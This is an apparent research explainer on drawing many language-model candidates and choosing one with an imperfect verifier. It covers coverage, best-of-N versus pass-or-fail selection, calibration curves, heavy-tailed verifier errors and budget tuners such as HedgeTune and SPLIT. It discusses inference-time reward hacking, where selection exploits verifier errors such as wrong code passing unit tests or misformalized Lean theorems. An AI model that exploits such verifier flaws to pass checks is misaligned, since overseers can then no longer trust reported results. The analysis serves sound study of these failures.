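# When to stop generating candidates under an imperfect verifier

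## Drawing many candidates and choosing one with a verifier

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. A system sends the same query to the model several times and shows the user only one of the answers. The model picks each next word partly at random, so the answers differ, and one may succeed where the rest fail. Each complete answer is a *candidate*. The *verifier* is whatever scores or accepts the candidates. It can be a suite of unit tests for a program, a proof checker, a trained scoring model, a second language model acting as judge, or a count of which answer appeared most often.

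The *pass rate* of a query is the probability that a single candidate for it is correct. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If the candidates are independent and the pass rate is p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, at a pass rate of 5%, fifty candidates include at least one correct answer 92% of the time.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one candidate solves, grows with the number of candidates. They drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the reports with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system of the time resolved 43%. On competition programming, the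 coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one candidate to 7.1% with 10,000. The logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law in the number of candidates. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern made repeated sampling look like a dependable way to solve more problems by using more computing time.

Coverage grows much faster on some problems than on others, which an average pass rate doesn't show. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten candidates would give 96% coverage. The measured pass rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra candidates help a lot on some queries and very little on others, which is a reason to ask whether every query should get the same number.

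### A wrong program that passes its tests

Drawing more candidates only increases coverage, the chance that at least one of them is correct. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a system needs another source of information about quality to pick the right one. That source can be wrong.

The *EvalPlus Poster*, a companion to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), shows a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The function sorts the shared elements, but its last line converts the sorted list into a set and back into a list. A Python set keeps no order, so this can undo the sorting. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function correctly returns [2, 3], but given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6]. HumanEval, the benchmark that contains the task, counted the function as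 correct because none of its tests caught the error.

The tests are the verifier here, and the *score* is their result for the candidate, a pass. The *true value* is how good the candidate really is, and this one is wrong. Two rates describe a verifier's errors: the *true-acceptance rate*, which is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the *false-acceptance rate*, which is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it depends on both the model and the verifier.

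Suppose the model writes a correct version of the function 60% of the time, the scrambled version 30% of the time, and something that fails the tests 10% of the time. The tests accept every correct candidate, so their true-acceptance rate is 100%. They also accept three in four wrong candidates, so their false-acceptance rate is 75%. Of every 90 candidates they accept, 60 are correct, which makes the precision 67%. Five candidates give 99% coverage, but a system that relies on these tests will return a correct function only about two times in three, whether it draws five candidates or five hundred.

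### Three ways to choose

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the system can submit any accepted candidate and abstain if the verifier accepts none. Iyengar derives the exact accuracy of this rule. Write τ for the true-acceptance rate and f for the false-acceptance rate. The chance that a candidate is correct and also passes the verifier is a = τp, and the chance that it passes at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). A system that draws N independent candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones submits a correct answer with probability

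(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. More sampling therefore only reduces abstentions. In the invented case, accuracy rises from 60% with one candidate to 66% with two, then levels off at 67%. Iyengar's proof also uses the fact that picking at random among the accepted candidates gives the same odds of a correct answer as taking the first one accepted. Under this rule, sampling further after the first acceptance doesn't improve accuracy.

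*Best-of-N* draws N candidates, gives each a graded score, and submits the one with the highest score. When N is large, that candidate nearly always comes from the very top of the score range, so precision there matters more than average precision. Best-of-N does well when the candidates at the top are mostly correct, but if they are mostly wrong, accuracy can fall as N rises.

*Majority vote* needs no outside check. The system groups the candidates by final answer and submits the most common one. This works well for questions with short answers, such as a number, but poorly for essays or programs, because two good ones seldom match. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that with enough candidates, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. On some queries that answer is wrong. Brown and colleagues also tried a hybrid that weights each vote by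 its candidate's score.

The best of these selectors depends on the task. Iyengar compared selectors on candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One selector submitted the candidate scored highest by Weaver, a system that pools many weak verifiers. It reached 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judge models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge (46–49%).

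An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the verifier by deliberately corrupting one. A model with about a billion parameters produced 32 candidates for each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A single candidate was right 20.9% of the time, and majority vote was right 45.5% of the time. A perfect verifier reached 77.2%, which equals the coverage. Flipping 10% of the verifier's verdicts cut accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, which is worse than majority vote.

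### Which verifiers come close to exact

Proof checkers are reliable verifiers only if the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In Lean, the most widely used system for machine-checked mathematics, a small core program called the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set is non-empty, it is false. If it replaces "there is a point at least as high as every other" with "every point has some point at least as high", it is trivially true, since each point is as high as itself. A model could then produce a valid proof without proving the intended theorem.

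Such slips are common in practice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks over five Lean benchmarks and their variants and collected 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a defect. Subtraction can cause errors because 2 − 3 equals 0 on Lean's natural numbers. They also describe a bug, since fixed, that let at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 through without the ordinary kernel check. When the theorem is stated correctly and the checker is patched, though, false acceptance is about as rare as it can be with any verifier.

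Unit tests check a finite list of cases, and even professional developers leave gaps in that list. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one such gap in SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of GitHub issues. The developers' test for Django issue 11276 checks only the output of a function called escape(). A patch that corrects this output passes, even if it omits a change that the fix also requires in urlize(), a downstream function that handles web links. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests test suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and on 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests whose result for the same patch could change from one run to the next.

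Coding agents also write their own tests, which reject most incorrect solutions but also many correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran agent-written tests against 82,579 candidate patches. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches, the highest rate among twelve agent set-ups, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in all 19 models it compared. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. In the records that *VerifierBench* analysed, 87.9–96.0% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, so drawing more candidates for such a task would not help.

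That leaves answer checkers, reward models and judge models. An answer checker compares a final answer with a key by fixed rules, and it typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. A reward model is a network trained to score each answer. A judge model is a language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that model-based verifiers mostly lean towards accepting answers. Adding judges helps less than one might hope, because their errors overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers get past at least six of eight judges.

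The table below compares six measured verifiers. Precision is calculated as a / s from each verifier's two rates, for a query with a pass rate of 20%.

| Verifier | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision at a 20% pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model), synthetic errors | 60.8% | 2.0% | 88% | Gupta and Joshi |
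| Verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | at most 5.4% | at least 76% | Yin and colleagues |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | at most 11.4% | at least 52% | Lu and colleagues |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 38% | Gupta and Joshi |
| One call to a randomly chosen judge, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 31% | Iyengar |

Some entries are given as "at most" because both teams counted crashes and time-outs as neither acceptance nor rejection. All the rates are averages over many tasks, so the precision column is a rough guide. The rule-based checker also has the answer key, which no deployed system has for a new question.

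The same verifier's precision varies with the query. If the judge in the last row kept its two rates, its precision would be 65% on a query that the model solves half the time and 17% on one that it solves a tenth of the time. Extra candidates are most needed on hard queries, where an accepted candidate is least likely to be correct.

### Three things called "adaptive"

Researchers use the word *adaptive* for three different designs, which Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, keeps apart.

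One approach is to fix the total number of candidates in advance and divide them among many queries, either before sampling or after a short first round. Nguyen's own method draws two candidates per question, stops where they agree, and splits the remaining candidates evenly among the questions where they disagree. With 16 candidates and four questions, if the first two candidates agree on two of the questions, those questions get two candidates each and the others get six each.

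Another is a *stopping rule*, which uses the candidates already drawn for a query to decide whether to draw one more. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares simple examples: stop at the first candidate whose score clears a threshold, or stop when one answer leads the vote by a set margin. The total compute is unknown beforehand because it depends on how many queries stop early.

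The word can also mean letting the model reason for longer within one candidate, with each step building on the last. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call this sequential scaling and distinguish it from parallel scaling, which draws independent candidates. Sequential scaling changes what a candidate is but doesn't determine how many to draw. Only the other two designs, dividing a budget and stopping early, help determine that number.

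### The question and five answers to it

Should a system choose the number of candidates separately for each query, and if so, by what rule? Stopping sooner on some queries would save compute. With an imperfect verifier, it could also improve accuracy, because past some point more candidates can make the submitted answer worse.

The simplest method is tuning on labelled data, which means trying several values of N on queries with known answers and using the best one for all queries. Optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to end a search, suggests drawing until the expected gain from one more candidate no longer justifies the extra computation. Prophet inequalities compare someone who must accept or refuse offers one at a time with someone who sees them all in advance. The corresponding rule is to set a threshold and take the first candidate that scores above it. Sequential testing treats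 each candidate as evidence and stops when the accumulated evidence is strong enough to settle on an answer. Pessimistic selection leaves N unchanged but marks down high scores where the verifier is least reliable, so that a large N does little harm.

The five disagree on three factual questions: how often accuracy falls at the budgets people use, whether anyone can predict the fall for a single query without labels, and whether hard queries should get more attempts or fewer.

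## Why accuracy can fall as candidates are added

Drawing more candidates can lower accuracy under best-of-N selection but never under pass-or-fail selection, because the two rules use the verifier's scores differently.

### Pass-or-fail selection levels off

The accuracy formula for pass-or-fail selection comes from following a system that stops at the first acceptance. As before, a is the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. For the first acceptance to come on draw k and be correct, the verifier must reject k − 1 candidates and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = N gives Iyengar's formula:

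(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Every term in the sum is positive, so another draw can only add to the total.

If a query has a pass rate of 20%, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, then the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.18, and the probability that any candidate is accepted is s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The system succeeds 18% of the time with one candidate, 54% with five and 66% with ten. More candidates can't raise the success rate above a / s, or 69%.

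False acceptances reduce accuracy only slightly when N is small. Iyengar shows that the loss is at most N × f, compared with a verifier that accepts the same share of correct candidates and no wrong ones. In the example, accuracy with two candidates is 31%, compared with 33% for that better verifier. With ten candidates, it is 66% compared with 86%. A trial with only a few candidates per query can therefore overstate how well a verifier will perform with more.

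In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out this ceiling early on, and also that the curve can bend down when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. They concluded that if a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many samples it draws.

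### Best-of-N depends on the top of the score range

Two rates are enough to describe a pass-or-fail verifier, but describing a verifier for best-of-N takes a curve. A candidate's rank, u, is the share of all the candidates the model might produce for the same query that score lower, so u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The *calibration curve*, Q(u), is the expected true value of a candidate at rank u. If candidates are either right or wrong, Q(u) is the share at that rank that are correct.

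A candidate at rank u wins a best-of-N contest if the other N − 1 candidates all rank lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N u^(N−1). The expected true value of the submitted candidate is therefore

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) both start from this integral. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't change it. As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. A flaw confined to that 1% would barely change the verifier's average accuracy, but it would affect nearly half of the submissions.

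Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more draw:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the change in the calibration curve at rank u. A new candidate matters only if it outscores the current leader, in which case its expected value replaces the leader's. The difference between the two values is the sum of the rises and falls in Q between their ranks. A change at rank u counts only if the leader is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new candidate is above u, which has probability 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is largest at u = N / (N + 1), so changes near the 91st percentile of scores matter most after 10 candidates, and changes near the 99th matter most after 100.

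To illustrate the formula, suppose that candidates in the bottom half by verifier score are correct 10% of the time, and those between the 50th and 95th percentiles are correct 60% of the time. In the top 5%, only 20% are correct, perhaps because one kind of polished wrong answer scores very well. The table compares best-of-N with a pass-or-fail rule that uses the same scores and accepts any candidate in the upper half.

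| Candidates | Best-of-N accuracy | Pass-or-fail accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 28% |
| 2 | 44% | 42% |
| 4 | 49% | 53% |
| 8 | 46% | 56% |
| 16 | 38% | 56% |
| 32 | 28% | 56% |
| 64 | 22% | 56% |

Best-of-N is most accurate with four candidates, and with 22 or more it is less accurate than submitting a single unchecked candidate. The accuracy of the pass-or-fail rule rises to 56%, the average precision of everything it accepts, and stays there. Iyengar proves the general version of this contrast, showing that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision of the highest score band, which is 20% here.

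### How often the curve can turn

The weights u^N (1 − u) are never negative, so if the calibration curve Q never falls, an extra draw can't lower expected accuracy. A fall in best-of-N accuracy therefore means that Q falls somewhere, usually near the top, where the weights are concentrated.

In the invented case, the net gain from one more draw is 0.25 × 0.5^N − 0.02 × 0.95^N. The positive term comes from the rise in Q at the 50th percentile, and the negative term from the drop at the 95th. The positive term halves with each draw, while the negative term shrinks by only a twentieth. From the fifth candidate on, the negative term is larger.

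The same reasoning applies to any calibration curve with a single peak. All the gains come from ranks below the peak and all the losses from ranks above it. Because u^N shrinks faster at the lower ranks, no later candidate will help once one has stopped helping. Accuracy then has one *turning point*, the number of candidates after which expected true value starts to fall. The optimal rule for these curves is to stop at the first draw whose expected value is zero or negative. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy changes direction no more often than Q does.

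The result needs the single-peak condition. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem without it, that accuracy changes direction at most once for any bounded true value, but it can change direction twice. If the top 0.1% of candidates in the invented case are always correct, accuracy peaks at 50% with five candidates, falls to 26% at 64 and rises to 71% at 1,000. Their proof counts the sign changes of a function that itself changes with N, which the theorem they rely on doesn't allow.

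If the calibration curve changes direction at most once, accuracy can follow only four shapes. The shape depends on whether accuracy rises or falls when the second candidate is added, and whether it rises or falls at large N. The first change depends on how the verifier ranks pairs, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. With two candidates, the verifier's choice matters only when one is correct and the other wrong. If each candidate is correct with probability p, and the correct one in such a pair scores higher with probability w, the second candidate changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2w − 1), which is positive when w is above one half. The direction at large N depends on which kind of candidate gets the most extreme scores.

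| Accuracy as N grows | Name in Khalaf and colleagues | Usual winner of a correct–wrong pair | Candidates with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement | Correct | Correct |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | Correct | Wrong |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | Wrong | Correct |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline | Wrong | Wrong |

Khalaf and colleagues instead use the slope of Q at its lowest ranks to infer whether accuracy rises or falls at first. The pair test is safer, because accuracy can fall from the second draw if Q rises only among the worst-scoring candidates and then falls.

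The number of candidates, N, is hard to choose when accuracy rises and then falls, because a trial with few candidates will show improvement. *Proxy exploitation* is any loss of true value caused by selecting more strongly on the verifier's score. This includes both the fall after an initial rise and a steady decline, but a trial with two or three candidates would expose the steady decline.

Each query has its own calibration curve, while a benchmark reports an average over many. The integral also holds for the average curve, but that curve can have a shape that no single query has. In an example from Gui and colleagues, easy queries peak early and hard queries peak late, so their average can have several peaks. If half the queries gain ten points of accuracy between 8 and 32 candidates and the other half lose ten, the benchmark shows no change. A single N chosen from the average would be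 too large for half the queries and too small for the rest.

### Which errors bend the calibration curve

A verifier can be right on average and still have a calibration curve that bends down. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error that is independent of that value. A very high score can then come from a good candidate or a large error, and selecting the top score favours both. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

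*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper is mainly about training a model against a learned score, but it also covers selecting only the candidates that score above a threshold, then raising that threshold. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the average over all candidates as the threshold rises, so selection gives no improvement. If instead the errors have a tail thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

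Gui and colleagues extend this to best-of-N with a bounded true value and add an intermediate case. If a correct candidate is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a score of 10 means an error of 9 for a correct candidate and 10 for a wrong one. How strongly the score indicates correctness depends on how much more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

With Gaussian errors, the smaller error is thousands of times more likely than the larger one, and this ratio keeps growing with the score. With Laplace errors, whose density falls off exponentially on either side of zero, the ratio stays the same however high the score. With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so at very high scores the two errors are about equally likely. The table gives the resulting chance that a candidate is correct, for a query with a pass rate of 20% and errors of scale 1. The heavy-tailed example is Student's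 t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 27% |

As N grows, the winning score rises and so falls in a lower row of the table. Best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% under Gaussian errors and levels off at 40% under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first, then falls back towards 20%, the pass rate of a single candidate.

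Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which error densities guarantee that the calibration curve never falls, whatever the mix of good and bad candidates. These are the densities whose logarithm is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, such as the Gaussian and Laplace densities. For any other error density, some pair of true values gives a calibration curve that falls somewhere.

Even in the favourable case, further gains require many more candidates. The largest of 1,000 standard Gaussian errors averages about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9, so a thousandfold increase in sampling raises the winning score only slightly. Under Laplace errors, accuracy quickly gets close to its plateau, and most of the candidates in a large sample barely improve it.

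When the verifier's errors have heavy tails, accuracy can peak at a small number of candidates, N. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for a query with a pass rate of 50% and Student's t errors, whose tails get thinner as the degrees of freedom increase. The best N was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these values, because the best N depends on the shape of the tail. The size of the errors mainly affects how high accuracy peaks.

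A high correlation between score and true value does not prevent a fall either. In their simulations of up to 512 candidates, errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom produced a fall at every correlation tested, from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom no fall appeared, though the theory predicts one with more candidates.

Accuracy that is still rising at the largest number of candidates tested may fall when more are added. Suppose a verifier has harmless Gaussian errors on nearly all candidates but a heavy-tailed error on one in 10,000. With 100 candidates, the rare errors can change accuracy by at most one percentage point, which most experiments would miss. With enough candidates, the one with the highest score is almost always one of these rare errors, and accuracy returns to that of a random pick.

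### When wrong answers have more variable scores

All of this assumes that errors are independent of quality, which is doubtful for real verifiers. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring, but their guarantee for light tails also requires independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice.

Verifier errors that depend on a candidate's true value can reduce accuracy more than independent heavy-tailed errors, which only bring it back to the average. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are Gaussian but their spread varies with the candidate's true value, the true value of the winner tends, as N grows, to whichever level has the most variable scores. Best-of-N therefore ends up with the best candidates if their scores vary most, but it does worse than random choice if the worst candidates' scores do,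 because it ends up selecting the worst.

In their simulations, true values ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7, and the verifier's errors varied most for the worst candidates. Best-of-N performance clearly fell within 512 candidates in four of six settings. The largest drop from peak to end was 1.94, more than half the range of true values, and left best-of-N worse than random choice. The verifier's rank accuracy, which measures how well it orders candidates overall, was still 0.83 in one of the settings where performance fell.

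Yano and colleagues analyze the case where the scores of correct and wrong candidates each follow a Gaussian distribution. They report that in real reward-model scores, correct candidates have the higher average, while wrong ones often have the larger variance. Suppose that correct candidates average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If half of all candidates are correct, a candidate that scores 2 is about twice as likely to be correct as wrong. But a candidate that scores 6 is sixty times as likely to be wrong as correct, because 6 is five standard deviations above the average for correct candidates and only four above the average for wrong ones.

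The highest of n Gaussian scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The top wrong score therefore climbs faster than the top correct score, and it catches up when the head start of the correct candidates is used up:

gap = (difference in standard deviations) × √(2 ln n),

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. Solving for n gives the crossover:

n ≈ exp(gap² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

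In the example the gap is 1 and the difference is 0.5, so the crossover is exp(2), or about 7 candidates.

Yano and colleagues describe this number as a scale. It isn't the exact optimum, because the formula for the highest score is accurate only for large n and the crossover leaves out the pass rate. For this example with a pass rate of 50%, evaluating the best-of-N integral gives a peak accuracy of 65% at five candidates. Accuracy is still 64% at seven candidates, so using the crossover as the budget would lose little accuracy here. At 100 candidates, accuracy is 45%, which is worse than submitting a single candidate.

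The crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. With the gap still at 1, reducing that difference from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the crossover from about 7 candidates to about 260. Reducing it to 0.2 moves the crossover to about 270,000, far beyond any ordinary budget. Two queries with similar scores can therefore need very different limits, and estimating the crossover from scores alone, as Yano and colleagues try to do, requires measuring that small difference accurately.

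## The case for one budget fixed in advance

The simplest way to set the number of candidates, N, is to choose it before any query arrives. The argument is that the turning point depends mainly on the model, the verifier and the type of task, which stay the same from one user to the next, so a team can measure it once on labelled examples and reuse that N.

A fixed N is also convenient. No candidate depends on another, so the system can generate them all at once. If one candidate takes 20 seconds, sixteen in parallel also take about 20 seconds, while a rule that checks each score before requesting the next candidate could take over five minutes to generate sixteen. The team knows the cost of a query in advance, and an auditor only has to check N and the labelled data used to choose it.

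### A tuned N is hard to beat in the worst case

Some theory supports this view. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study the *win rate*, the chance that the submitted answer beats a single fresh answer from the same model, with ties counting half. If answers are either right or wrong, win rate rises linearly with accuracy. They measure a verifier by its *pairwise error*, roughly how often it misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better.

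They bound how far best-of-N can fall short of any target system in win rate. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first, N times the pairwise error, grows with N because selecting from more candidates turns up more of the verifier's mistakes. The second is the part of the target's behaviour that is too rare in the model for N draws to reach, and it shrinks as N grows.

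Suppose the verifier misjudges one pair in a thousand, and the target always submits an answer from the model's best 2%. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the shortfall is 0.81 with 10 candidates, 0.05 with 50 and 0.20 with 200. The best number of candidates balances the bound's two terms.

Sriraman and Block also prove that any method that only samples answers and reads their scores, even one with a clever stopping rule, does about as badly in some case, up to a logarithmic factor. However, their analysis considers one query at a time, so the best N could differ from one query to the next. The limit also describes worst cases, and a stopping rule may still do better on ordinary ones.

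### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method for finding the best N from labelled data. It has four steps:

1. Generate many candidates and record each one's score and true value. The true value can come from an answer key, or from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each score with its rank u. The true values, arranged by rank, estimate the calibration curve Q(u).
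3. Treat N as a continuous quantity and write down the slope of expected true value with respect to N.
4. Find the N at which the slope is zero, using a standard numerical method, and round it to a whole number.

The slope comes from differentiating the best-of-N integral, which gives the condition

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below rank e^(−1/N) and positive above it, so raising N moves weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At N = 10, the dividing line is at about the 90th percentile. The slope is zero when the value gained above the line equals the value lost below it. If expected true value has a single peak in N, this happens only at the best N.

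Khalaf and colleagues test HedgeTune on an artificial calibration curve proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a candidate's percentile rank under the verifier, scaled so that its peak is 1. True value rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top rank. With N candidates, the expected true value of the one selected is proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)), which peaks at N = √156, or about 12.5, and HedgeTune finds this peak. The expected value is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with twelve or thirteen, and 0.27 with a hundred.

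A formula from Gui and colleagues avoids the search for a zero. It applies to K labelled candidates for one query, ranked from lowest score to highest. If the system draws N of them at random, the candidate in position j has the highest score in the draw with probability C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

For example, suppose five candidates, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. Best-of-N is then right 40% of the time with one candidate, 50% with two, 40% with three, 20% with four and never with five. Averaging such results over many queries estimates the accuracy for every N up to K, so a second peak in that range would be visible.

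### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of candidates. The number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so there is always at least one candidate. HedgeTune can tune μ the same way it tunes N. If the average is ten candidates, about 94% of queries get between 5 and 15. The number doesn't depend on any scores, so the system can still generate the candidates in parallel.

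Best-of-Poisson uses randomness to address a standard problem in alignment, which is how to raise the average score while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. KL divergence measures that change. The ideal solution multiplies the model's probability for each answer by e^(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly to favour high scores. Sampling from it directly is impractical because it requires summing over every possible answer. When scores are expressed as ranks, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average score with a KL divergence at most 0.007 above the ideal. A team can adjust μ to cover the whole range from weak to strong selection without retraining the model.

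In practice, best-of-Poisson has only a tiny advantage over ordinary best-of-N. By the paper's formulas, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.403, while best-of-Poisson with the same average rank has 1.398 but needs 10.9 candidates on average. Best-of-Poisson also has a turning point, so it needs the same tuning.

### How well tuning worked in their experiments

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with Pythia-1.4B. They treated a reward model's scores as the true values, then corrupted the top 5% to 20% of the scores so that better summaries in that group scored lower. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson both improved at first and then got worse, and HedgeTune located the peaks.

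Even with only the top 5% corrupted, a tuned softer rule, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores, did 10% better than best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates. The measure was the chance that the chosen summary's true value beat a random summary's by at least 10%.

A second experiment used verifiers with errors that arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues took 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and treated the scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true values. For verifiers, they trained much smaller reward models to imitate AlpacaRM, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. They trained half of these verifiers on data in which 25% of the labels were wrong.

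With some verifiers, true value rose and then fell as N grew. With others, it fell from the start, so the best N was 1. In a few cases, it fell or stayed flat before rising at large N. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and less training data. The prompts and answers were the same throughout, so changing the verifier alone changed the best N.

These experiments give little evidence about whether a tuned N carries over to new queries. The first uses only one prompt, and in the second, the reported best N was chosen and evaluated on the same 800 prompts.

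### The SPLIT planner

Iyengar tested a planner called SPLIT on tasks it had not seen. SPLIT decides which models to sample from, how many candidates to draw, and either how many verifier calls to make or how strict the verifier should be. It starts from a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 candidates for each of a set of tasks. From the pilot it estimates three things:

- how pass rates vary across tasks
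- how often different models fail on the same tasks
- how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates.

SPLIT then uses the pass-or-fail accuracy formula to predict the accuracy of each combination that fits the budget, and picks the best.

In most tests, Iyengar ran a pilot with 32 candidates per task on half the tasks and scored the resulting plan on the other half. For the 128 MATH problems, the pilot required labelling 2,048 candidates per model. Across the benchmarks, some version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

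| Rule | Largest loss (points) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | 20.7 | MATH |
| Sample equally from all models | 16.7 | MATH |
| Use the strongest model | 12.7 | MATH |
| Split compute between solutions and checks by a published power law | 12.0 | MATH |
| Make as many judge calls per candidate as possible | 3.8 | GPQA |
| Submit a random patch, with no verifier | 3.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
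| Accept patches that score above 0.5 | 2.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Make one judge call per candidate | 2.6 | GPQA |
| SPLIT, version suited to the setting | 0.8 | CodeContests |

The MATH results and the SPLIT result in the table use a simulated verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and, on average, 10% of wrong ones.

Most of these rules fail because the best choice changes with the budget. One candidate from Llama-3-70B uses about as much of the budget as eight from Llama-3-8B. On MATH, a budget of four small-model candidates is too small for the strongest-model rule to make a single attempt, while SPLIT draws three candidates from the smaller model and reaches 36%.

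On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowers the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejects some correct patches and there is no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT uses no filter for a single attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts, and a stricter filter for four or more.

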